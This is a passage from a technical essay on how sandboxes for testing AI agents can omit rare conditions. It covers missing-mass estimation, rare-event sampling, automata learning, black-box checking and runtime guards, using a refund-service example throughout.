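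*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested the law on code world models. A language model writes a program that predicts how a system responds to actions, and a planner tries out sequences of actions in the program before choosing one. The program counts as verified if it reproduces a sample of transitions from the real system. This resembles repairing a sandbox from traces, with the program as the sandbox and the planner as the agent.

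In the main example, the real system is a cart that moves along a line and starts near position 0. It earns a small reward to the left of −6 and would earn a larger one to the right of 12, but a wall stops it before it gets there. A planner whose model includes the wall goes left. A planner using a simulator that omits the wall but is exact everywhere else drives the cart to the right, where it hits the wall. The simulator still predicts that the cart can pass through, so the planner makes the same mistake at every step until the episode ends.

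The check compares the simulator with 40 runs of random actions. Such runs seldom take the cart far, so the probability of missing the wall depends on where it is:

| Position of the wall | Random runs that touch it | Probability that 40 runs all miss it | Planner's score if its simulator lacks the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | less than 0.001% | less than 0.001 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | less than 0.001 |
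| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | less than 0.001 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

With a correct simulator, the planner scores 17.77 at every position. Aguilar Martín also ran 300 separate checks with the wall at 8, and 66.7% of them accepted the simulator that omits the wall, close to the prediction.

The planner hit the wall in every episode, while only 1.1% of random runs touched the wall at 8. The rate r describes the runs used for checking, and an agent can meet the same condition far more often. Here, the planner went to the wall because the faulty simulator predicted a reward behind it. An agent developed in a faulty sandbox could likewise learn to rely on the sandbox's errors.

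A stricter comparison would not have helped. Aguilar Martín varied the permitted difference between prediction and reality from a billionth to 0.3, and the probability of missing the wall stayed the same, because the simulator has no error until the cart reaches the wall. Doubling the drag on the cart changed every run, so the check always caught that error, even though it did the planner no harm.

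Aguilar Martín then had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini write the simulators from a description that left out the wall at 8. In 20 separate samples, no run touched the wall. Every time, the model wrote a simulator without a wall, the check accepted it, and the planner failed. No method could have done better from these samples alone, because two simulators that differ only at the wall make identical predictions for every recorded transition. Only prior knowledge or a better description could favour the correct one.

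### Repair after the condition has appeared

When the sample did include the missing condition, the models usually found the rule if it was one-dimensional. On the cart and a pendulum with a hard stop, they wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 draws. A draw is one attempt to write a simulator, and many draws shared the same random sequences, so they are not independent trials. In two of the other six draws, the model wrote a patch that covered only the area around the observed contacts, and the check rejected both. In the other four, the model wrote the correct stop for the pendulum but invented a second one on the opposite side. The check accepted these because no run in their samples had reached the invented stop.

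The models did much worse with two-dimensional regions, where an object moves in a plane and freezes if its next step would enter a certain area. They recovered the rule in none of 156 draws, whether the area was a circle or a square, even with extra guidance and three times as many attempts at revision. In half of the 76 draws with the standard circular version, the model replaced the circle with a straight boundary.

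The models could write the circular rule correctly when told it. When given the circle's location but not its radius, GPT-5.4 worked out the radius exactly in 20 of 20 draws. When told only that the area was circular, it recovered the circle in 0 of 20, while a standard least-squares fit recovered it from 12 of the same 20 samples. When Aguilar Martín supplied contacts from a wider arc of the circle, the fit succeeded on all 20 samples, but GPT-5.4 still succeeded on none.

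Engineers may have a clear record of a discrepancy and still get the wrong correction from a language model. Suppose refunds over 500 time out only if the order is also more than 30 days old. A model might omit the second condition and write a rule that all refunds over 500 time out. If the regression traces include a large refund on a recent order, they expose the mistake. Otherwise the sandbox raises false alarms about large refunds on recent orders. It seems safer to have people specify which variables could matter and what form the rule might take, and then find the thresholds numerically or with further queries to the real service.

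The miss probability is a mathematical result, so it applies to any system with independent runs. The repair rates are much less certain to generalise. Aguilar Martín designed all three systems around this problem, their responses are deterministic, and most of the evidence comes from two models in one family. Neither model had a curve-fitting tool, which a coding agent could run, and newer models may do better even without one. But a payment service follows discrete rules, and in an earlier study of discrete games, Aguilar Martín found that language models often failed to learn a rule even from examples that showed it.

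The harm also depends on the agent. The missing wall hardly affected a second planning method because its search seldom reached that far. This method had no more information about the wall than the first, and its short search could also have missed real rewards.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The formula (1 − r)^N requires r, which testers can't measure for a condition that has never appeared. But they can estimate the total probability of all unseen conditions, called the missing mass, from the number of conditions that have appeared exactly once.

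Suppose each run shows one condition, and condition i has probability rᵢ. After N runs, the expected missing mass is the sum of rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)^N over all conditions. The expected number of conditions seen exactly once is the sum of N·rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)^(N−1). Dividing this by N gives almost the same sum as before. If f₁ is the number of conditions seen once, the estimate is therefore

missing mass ≈ f₁/N.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. On average, it is too high by at most 1/N.

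In an invented example, engineers have sorted 10,000 deployment traces from a refund agent into 40 conditions, such as "timeout, then completed". Twelve conditions appear once and six appear twice. The estimated missing mass is 12/10,000, or 0.12%, so about one new trace in 830 should show a condition absent from the original 10,000. At 50,000 refunds a month, about 60 should show such a condition.

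A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many conditions are missing. If f₂ is the number of conditions seen twice, the estimate is about f₁²/(2f₂), which is 12 in this example. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) uses Chao1 to judge how complete a log of events is, and notes that it yields a lower bound. So the engineers should expect at least 12 more conditions, which on average appear in no more than about one trace in 10,000.

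The guarantees for the Good–Turing estimate are loose. A bound quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) says that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/N).

For 10,000 traces and 95% confidence, this is 5.1 percentage points, over forty times the estimate of 0.12%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/N, or a typical error of 0.8 percentage points here. Both figures allow for the least favourable mix of conditions. Because only twelve conditions were seen exactly once, the real error is probably much smaller, but 0.12% is still a rough estimate.

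#### Experience from software fuzzing

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to ecologists counting species in a forest, with each path through the program as a species. In one test of an image library, 447 paths had appeared exactly once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs. Dividing the number of these paths by the number of inputs gives an estimated probability of 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate was 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program. Since a crash would have counted as a new path, the estimate is also an upper bound on the estimated probability that the next input causes a crash.

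An agent's trace can contain several new conditions at once, which makes the simple estimate too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program whose hundredth run enters a rarely used section and covers over a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by the 100 runs gives a "probability" of 10.21. The paper instead counts the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method reduced the median error to a fifth. In the refund example, if the twelve rare conditions had all occurred in eight traces, the estimate would fall from 0.12% to 0.08%.

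Many fuzzers also learn from earlier inputs, so their chance of finding a particular error changes during the test. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) developed new estimators for this case. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), that work showed that existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk. The same problem would arise if an AI agent chose each new safety test based on the last one.

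#### Uses in AI evaluation

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) applies the species comparison to panels of AI agents that evaluate another system. These panels find common problems early and need more runs to find rare ones. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) estimates the probability of meanings that a language model could express but that are missing from a sample of its answers. Neither paper estimates which conditions an agent's sandbox lacks, though the method would also apply to deployment traces.

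The result depends heavily on how finely people divide the conditions. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied data from wearable motion sensors. One dataset had 14 states when they distinguished only activities, and 78 when they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the probability fell in states with fewer than five observations. Pal and colleagues calculated this from observed frequencies, so it describes thinly covered states rather than unseen ones, but the Good–Turing estimate of unseen conditions also depends on the divisions. The estimated missing mass approaches 100% if every refund amount counts as a separate condition, because almost every trace is then unique, and it is close to zero if all refunds count as one condition. Neither number would help the engineers, who need categories that separate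 cases the service treats differently.

### Ways to see rare conditions sooner

OpenAI's team suggests stratified sampling, which means taking more samples from situations where problems are likely and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose 1% of refunds are large, and one large refund in 1,000 completes after its timeout. An ordinary sample needs about 300,000 refunds for a 95% chance of including such a case, while a sample of only large refunds needs about 3,000. Multiplying the rate in this smaller sample by 1% gives the rate of such cases among all refunds. This method only helps if evaluators already suspect that large refunds are a problem.

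Importance sampling applies a similar correction to each result. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more frequent, then weights each answer x by p(x)/q(x), where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the altered one. An answer that has become 1,000 times more likely therefore counts as one thousandth. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

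This works because the developer of a language model can calculate p(x). Engineers can't reweight an outside payment service's behaviour in this way, because nobody can calculate the probability that it will return a particular response. They can still reweight the requests they send, since they can tell from their logs how common each kind of request is.

Another method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. For long responses, the program keeps the prompts that produced the longest responses so far, generates variations on them, and repeats this with a higher length threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four stages, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The estimate can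 require as few as 200 responses.

The method needs a measure that rises gradually as the system approaches failure. Response time could serve for timeouts caused by a busy server, but a rule that applies only above 500 has no effect to measure at 499. Eshra and colleagues also stress that their probabilities refer to artificially generated prompts and don't estimate rates in deployment.

Deliberate search for failures, as in red teaming, shows that a failure is possible but not how often ordinary use would trigger it. That frequency is important for a forecast but matters little for repairing a sandbox, where a single confirmed trace proves that a response is missing. The cart's planner in effect did such a search, and it found the wall in every episode. Running the agent itself against a safe copy of the real service may therefore reveal more than a large number of random requests.

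Testers can also check a corrected sandbox against traces they didn't use to correct it. If the correction uses N runs and the check uses M new ones, both miss the condition with probability (1 − r)^(N+M). For the wall at 8, adding 40 new runs lowers this probability from 63% to 40%, the same as using 80 runs from the start.

The more distinctive benefit of new traces is catching programs that fit only their own sample. Aguilar Martín took 650 simulators that had perfectly reproduced their own samples and tested them on new samples of the same size. Forty failed, and in 39 of these the only errors concerned the missing condition. But three of the four simulators with an invented stop passed again, because no run in the new samples reached the stop either.

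### Conditions that the source cannot produce

All of these methods assume that the condition can occur in the sampled runs. If it can't, r is zero, and the chance of missing it, (1 − r)^N, is 1 for any number of runs. The two-state refund sandbox never returns a timeout, so no number of runs in it would reveal one.

The Good–Turing estimate cannot detect a condition that the sandbox never produces. After a few thousand varied runs in that sandbox, every response it can give will have appeared many times. No condition will have appeared only once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, which is correct for the sandbox but not for the real service. Böhme notes the same limit in fuzzing, where the estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) write in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach.

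The other methods have the same limit. Stratified sampling can only select from existing cases. Importance sampling requires the altered system to be able to produce everything the original can, because no weight can make up for an outcome that never appears. A deliberate search inside the sandbox explores only what the sandbox's builders programmed, and new acceptance traces from the same source miss whatever that source omits.

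Deployment data are a better source, but even a huge number of logs from careful agents would lack the second refund request. Similarly, OpenAI's team argues that even stratified sampling will miss the risks created by a model's new abilities or tools if old conversations don't give the model enough opportunity to use them.

Some gaps of this kind are harmless. In Aguilar Martín's two-dimensional system, the object freezes before it enters the forbidden area, so no sample can show what would happen inside, but a simulator can be wrong about the interior without affecting any plan. In the refund service, the gap matters because a careless agent can reach the state that the careful agents' logs leave out.

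## Do the convergence guarantees survive the scale of real deployments?

An automata learner chooses its own requests, so it can reach states that are missing from the logs of careful agents. L* provably finds every state and then stops, but only under six conditions. The service must have finitely many states, stay the same during learning, give the same answers to the same requests, and return to its initial state on demand. The learner must also be given the full set of possible inputs, and a counterexample whenever its model is wrong. CEGAR also needs finitely many states, but it needs a complete description of the system instead of the other five conditions. The services that agents use break all six conditions to some degree.

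### How large the learned models are

In *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015) used LearnLib to learn a model of the software that tracks the status of Océ printers and copiers. The model is one of the largest learned from an industrial system. LearnLib built hypotheses effectively but could not find counterexamples to some of them, so the team had to develop a new testing method. Learning the model took around 60 million queries in total, according to Radboud University's benchmark page, *Engine State Manager of Oce Printer*.

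| System | Inputs | States | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Océ status software | 77 | 3,410 | About 60 million queries |
| Largest chip-machine component tested by Kruger and colleagues | 72 | 115 | L# found 27 states within a million symbols |
| SSH servers, which handle secure remote logins | Not given | About 34 on average | Two days for one real server |

The Océ team could confirm that its model was correct by comparing it with a second model it built from a description of the software's design, but sandbox builders can rarely make this check.

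Agents' environments are larger in every respect. Henry, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) write in *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* that the best current algorithms do not scale beyond a few hundred input and output symbols. *MultiVerse* has 809 tools, and if each tool had only three kinds of arguments worth distinguishing, the learner would have to handle 2,427 inputs. The number of states grows even faster. A single order in the invented refund service has four states, so ten independent orders have 4¹⁰, or more than a million.

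Sessions are also long. The reference solutions in *MultiVerse* take a median of 17 calls, and a coding agent may make hundreds. Deployments can produce enough traces, since Anthropic's search for security incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, far more than the 60 million queries for the Océ model. But such logs contain answers to few of the queries that a learner would choose.

### Services with unlimited data

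A payment service has no fixed number of states, because customers can always place another order. L* then no longer has a limit on the number of counterexamples, and there may always be another difference to find. Two weaker guarantees remain. Each hypothesis still agrees with every observation in the table. The sampling guarantee does not depend on the number of states, so it still holds for sequences that are common in the sample.

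Register automata address part of this problem. They are state machines with a few storage cells, called registers, and their transitions can compare a new value with a stored one. A small machine can therefore require a refund's order number to match an earlier payment's, however many order numbers exist.

Learning these machines takes many tests. *Active Learning of Industrial Software with Data* reports an industrial trial in which the algorithm SL* was very suitable for systems of limited size but did not scale well enough for more complex ones. In *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning*, Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) use earlier test results to run only the tests needed for the next step. Their algorithm needs significantly fewer tests than SL* or its best successor, but it handles only equality comparisons.

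Fortz and colleagues report that existing methods can compare values for equality or order, but none can discover a constant it hasn't been given. The refund service's threshold of 500 is such a constant. The category-splitting method of Howar and colleagues can detect that the service treats 20 and 800 differently, so a learner for this service would need both category splitting and value comparison. Fortz and colleagues list combining such extensions as an open problem.

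### Services that change during learning

*Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports the two days for the SSH server and attributes about half of that time to testing the final model. Learning the same kind of model from a simulated server takes about 40 seconds, so nearly all of the two days is spent waiting for the real system. At one query per second, the 60 million queries for the Océ software would take almost two years. A thousand parallel accounts would reduce this to about 17 hours, but few payment providers would tolerate the traffic.

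Whether two days is fast enough depends on how much the learner tries to model at once. Suppose 35 services each change at random, once every 60 days on average. The chance that a particular service stays the same for two days is e^(−2/60), or 97%, but the chance that all 35 do is e^(−70/60), or 31%. A learner that needed two days to model the whole collection would therefore usually finish with an outdated model.

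New versions of the agent matter less, although OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 averaged only a little over two months apart. A model of the payment service stays valid when the agent changes because it describes how the service responds to requests, whichever agent sends them.

Most methods for updating an old model assume that the system changes rarely enough for each round of learning to finish between changes. C3AL, a framework from Fortz and colleagues, is an exception. It detects changes automatically and repairs the model without waiting for a stable period. It does a lot of extra computation to reduce the number of tests on the real system, which seems worthwhile when each test is a payment. So far it covers only ordinary finite state machines.

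After a change, the sampling guarantee weakens gradually. Suppose the model was wrong on at most a fraction ε of the old traffic. Let η be the total variation distance between old and new traffic, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of request sequences. If the service itself is unchanged, the model is wrong on at most

ε + η

of the new traffic. If the service has changed too, the fraction of new sequences that now get different responses must be added. With ε = 1% and η = 5%, the limit is 6%. But η can be large even when the service stays the same, for example when a new agent retries after timeouts and the old one did not.

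Services also differ between customers at any one time. A payment service with 20 independent on-off settings has over a million variants, and Fortz and colleagues note that methods that learn variants one by one can cover only a small sample. A company that tests its own agent, however, needs to learn only the variant it uses.

### Varying answers and actions nobody can undo

Fortz and colleagues say that learning a system whose answers vary remains an open problem despite several proposals, and that researchers have scarcely studied systems with hidden changes of state, such as a payment that completes after its timeout. For systems like these, a counterexample can still show what the model lacks, but not that anything in it is wrong.

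One workaround lets L* continue by sending every input that gets varying answers to a dead-end state. That may be reasonable for a measuring device with an occasional glitch, but in the refund service it would erase everything that follows a timeout from the learned model, including the second payment.

Starting each query with a new order resets the refund service, but it doesn't reset the provider's opinion of the account or undo emails already sent. Some algorithms work without resets, including some that use a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the system has reached. Fortz and colleagues warn that these algorithms rest on further assumptions and are not straightforward to apply. In the refund service, the learner would find out from the outputs of the sequence "small refund, balance" that an order had been paid twice, but it would be stuck in that state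 because no request makes the order open again.

### Unlisted inputs and missing counterexamples

Knowing which tools an agent has doesn't tell us all the text it can put into them. A guarantee from automata learning covers only the inputs given to the learner, which a mapper translates into real requests. Engineers usually write these mappers by hand, which Fortz and colleagues call tedious. Pellen and colleagues suggest that language models could help write them. Howar and colleagues' method can sort the inputs automatically, but only if a finite number of categories is enough. For an agent that can browse the web or run its own code, it is hard to see how anyone could list the inputs.

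The search for counterexamples is the worst bottleneck. Consider an illustration with 500 abstract inputs, where the testers allow for three more states than the model has. The middle part of the W-method's tests then contributes a factor of

500⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰.

At 1,000 tests per second, this would take about two years for each known state, even with only one test per sequence. These tests also stay close to known states, while an agent may go hundreds of calls further. In practice, Pellen and colleagues, whose systems have up to 200 inputs, could run such test suites only for states within two inputs of a known one.

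Fortz and colleagues note that most test methods were designed to confirm a model rather than to find its mistakes quickly, so they ignore much of the information already in the hypothesis. Logs and access to source code could guide the search. Measuring the quality of an unfinished model is also largely an open problem, so engineers who stop the learning process early can only estimate by sampling how far it was from finishing.

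### Finding violations before the model is complete

Testers often want to know only whether a rule can fail, which may not require learning the whole model. Black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed in 1999, searches for failures while learning is still under way. It is the forerunner of Groce and colleagues' adaptive model checking and works the same way, but without an old model to start from. A model checker searches each new hypothesis for a violation of the rule, and running that violation on the system shows whether it is real or a counterexample that the learner can use to correct the hypothesis. Ordinary testing of the hypothesis begins only when the model checker finds no violation.

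A false alarm thus exposes an error in the model with one query, whereas random testing might need thousands. Pellen and colleagues also add a monitor that checks the rule on every query. In the refund service, this monitor would raise the alarm at the query "large refund, small refund, balance", which returns 2. L* sends that query before it builds its first hypothesis.

Most researchers who combined learning with model checking had checked only the final model. Pellen and colleagues compared this approach with black-box checking, which also checks the intermediate models produced during learning. They used 77 models of real protocol software and controllers, with 310 known violations of safety rules. Ordinary learning could finish the models behind 118 of these violations. For those 118, black-box checking needed 4,047 queries on average, against 251,733 for learning the full model first.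 For each violation, black-box checking needed on average 3% of the queries that full learning did, and at most 53%.

The hardest systems were 30 controllers based on software from the chip-machine maker ASML, taken from the 2019 RERS verification contest. Black-box checking found 96% of their 182 violations, apparently counting any violation found in at least one of 50 runs. The paper's other totals imply that an average run found about 82%. The largest controller has 3,966 states, but hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to reveal that it breaks 5 of its 17 rules.

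These savings mostly disappear when the system obeys its rules. For 43 systems that ordinary learning could finish and that satisfied at least one rule, black-box checking needed on average 92% as many queries as ordinary learning to finish, and for one system it needed 117%. Even then, the result was a model in which neither the model checker nor the tests had found a problem, which doesn't prove that the system obeys its rules.

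Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with testing based on the rules alone, using 48 violations that black-box checking could find with low to moderate effort. Black-box checking found all 48 in every run, while the other method found 32 at least once, even though it could run ten times as many tests. The choice of violations favoured black-box checking, but the gap is large.

All of these systems were simulations of previously learned deterministic models. Pellen and colleagues estimate that the same experiments on real implementations would take decades. The rules for the RERS controllers were also generated artificially. So the results provide little evidence about services with random timeouts, or about how quickly the method would find a violation through a provider's rate-limited interface.

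The violating sequence may be the most useful result for a sandbox, because it is a test the sandbox lacked. Engineers can put an agent in that situation to see what it does.

### Learning services separately

If 35 independent services have four states each, their combination has 4³⁵ states, or about 10²¹. Learning each service separately involves only 140 states in total. Compositional learning aims for this reduction even when nobody knows in advance which inputs belong to which component.

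Henry and colleagues built a tool for this called CoalA. It starts with a guess about how the inputs divide into groups and runs L* separately for each group. When an observation of the whole system contradicts every possible combination of the separate models, CoalA changes the groups and restarts the affected learners. Groups can overlap, because components may have to take some steps together.

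Shared steps make the evidence harder to interpret. Suppose an agent can send a refund confirmation only if the payment service and the email service both allow it. If the confirmation is sent, both services allowed it. If it is refused, at least one service refused, but the result doesn't show which, so the learner may correct the wrong model. CoalA therefore marks some answers as unknown and can withdraw conclusions that later turn out to be false. Henry and colleagues prove that CoalA ends with a correct result if the answers to its equivalence queries are correct.

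The tests of CoalA covered more than 630 systems. On most of those with parallel components, it needed fewer queries than learning the system as a whole, by up to five orders of magnitude for membership queries and one for equivalence queries. The smaller reduction in equivalence queries matters more for agents, because someone must still look for differences in the behaviour of the whole system, and a rare interaction between two services is easy to miss.

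This is still probably the most promising answer to the problem of scale. When one provider changes its service, engineers would need to relearn only that model and recheck its connections. In the earlier example, this raises the chance of finishing before the next change from 31% to 97%.

### Limiting the claim to a monitored domain

Developers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. They make safety claims only for that domain, and the car must detect when it is about to leave it.

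The same idea can make a wrong sandbox good enough. The two-state refund sandbox is wrong only about refunds over 500, so it needs no correction if the company has employees handle those and leaves the rest to the agent. The domain must also exclude orders on which somebody has already attempted a large refund, since that refund may still be pending. A monitor can check both conditions before the agent acts. A domain defined as "no payment completes late" would be useless, because nobody can tell in advance whether a payment will be late.

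Sanjit Seshia's *Introspective Environment Modeling* (2019) turns the choice of domain into a formal problem. An algorithm examines the system and derives assumptions about the environment under which the system is certain to behave correctly, instead of trying to model everything around it. The system must be able to monitor these assumptions while it runs. Seshia described a solution for a simplified version of the problem, in which a planner follows rules written in temporal logic.

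For the careful refund agent, one assumption would be that the balance includes every completed payment and no payment is still on its way, and another would be that nobody else is refunding the same order. The first is true of the invented service but false of any service with late commits. Such assumptions are much harder to derive from a language model than from a planner, because a language model has no compact description of how it decides. But people can write candidate assumptions by hand and check deployment traces for violations. A violation is a reason to withdraw the agent at once from cases where the assumption fails, even if correcting the sandbox takes weeks.

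A guard can reduce the number of assumptions further. Singh and colleagues discuss runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified component blocks unsafe actions whatever the complex system does. The safety claim then depends mainly on what the guard can observe, how fast it reacts and whether it can stop the action. The claim stops depending on the agent's judgement only if the guard does not share the agent's weaknesses. For example, a guard that reads the same balance as the agent would also see 0 after a late commit and allow the retry.

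A better guard would keep its own list of orders and allow only one refund request for each, whatever the service answered. It would need no model of timeouts, and it would prevent double payments as long as every refund went through it and no single request caused two payments. Some customers would wait longer for their money because an employee would have to handle each failed refund.

### The weakest evidence sets the limit

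Singh and colleagues give a rule for deciding how much a sandbox result supports a claim about deployment. They grade each kind of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong. Let Rel(D) be the set of kinds that claim D needs, meaning those whose failure would be enough to invalidate it, and let e(d) be the grade of kind d. The support for the claim is at most

L(D) = min e(d), over all d in Rel(D).

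Evidence that is too unclear to grade counts as absent. One worked case concerns agents tested on imitation websites and tools. Even if the records are complete and the tests repeatable, support for the claim that the agent is safe with real accounts is absent if nothing shows that permission controls would contain it there. The tests do support the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the tools it had in the sandbox.

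Here is how the rule might apply to the refund sandbox, for the claim that a certain agent will never pay an order twice in real use. The grades are invented:

| Necessary evidence | Original sandbox | After adding the timeout and the pending state |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records of requests and responses | Strong | Strong |
| Realistic faults | Absent | Moderate |
| Realistic timing, including late payments | Weak | Weak |
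| Comparison with results from real use | Absent | Weak |
| Limit on the claim | Absent | Weak |

The correction was worth making, but it raises the limit by only one step. Timing and comparison with real use are now tied for the lowest grade, so the engineers must improve both to raise it further. Adding more faults or running a million more tests would not raise it. OpenAI has made one such comparison with real use, checking its forecasts against real rates after release, but for common misbehaviour rather than rare double payments.

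The rule sets an upper limit and doesn't estimate safety. If a claim needs four independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%, even though none looks weak alone. Singh and colleagues say that strong grades throughout would not prove that the evidence is sufficient. The result also depends on who chooses the necessary kinds of evidence and assigns the grades. Singh and colleagues require a written reason for each choice and forbid dropping a kind of evidence because its grade is inconvenient, but a company grading its own sandbox could still be generous. I expect the rule to be most useful for choosing what to repair next.

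### Can a world model support a guarantee?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia, proposes a more ambitious use of environment models. Its approach has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the world model can include explicit uncertainty.

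Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to models and not to the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model or measure in enough detail. The refund example illustrates the first objection on a small scale, because CEGAR's proof about the two-state sandbox was correct but the real service still paid twice.

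Supporters can answer that a world model can be imprecise as long as it includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes things that couldn't. For the guard that allows one refund request per order, a very crude model is enough, in which each request leads to at most one payment, at any time and with any response. Many payment services probably fit this description, and the rule follows from it immediately. Nobody has a comparable model of what happens after an agent sends a persuasive email to a stranger, so the dispute is partly about which claims people want to prove.

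Work from 2026 gives the critics more support on broad world models. Singh and colleagues graded families of sandboxes for physical AI systems on how well they support the claims people would want to make about deployment. No family received a strong grade for the fidelity of its simulated world, the realism of its machinery, or evidence that its results carry over to reality. They also warn about learned world models. Cosmos, which generates simulated scenes for training robots, can produce convincing images of physically wrong contact between objects. Tool simulators based on language models have the same weakness.

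Better automated proof would help with the verifier, but it would not reveal a response missing from the world model. Fortz and colleagues still list hidden states, varying answers and the quality of learned models as open problems. A world model of an agent's environment would need progress on all three. For now, guarantees seem realistic for narrow rules that a guard can enforce at a single point, such as a payment interface, but out of reach for an agent's effects in general.
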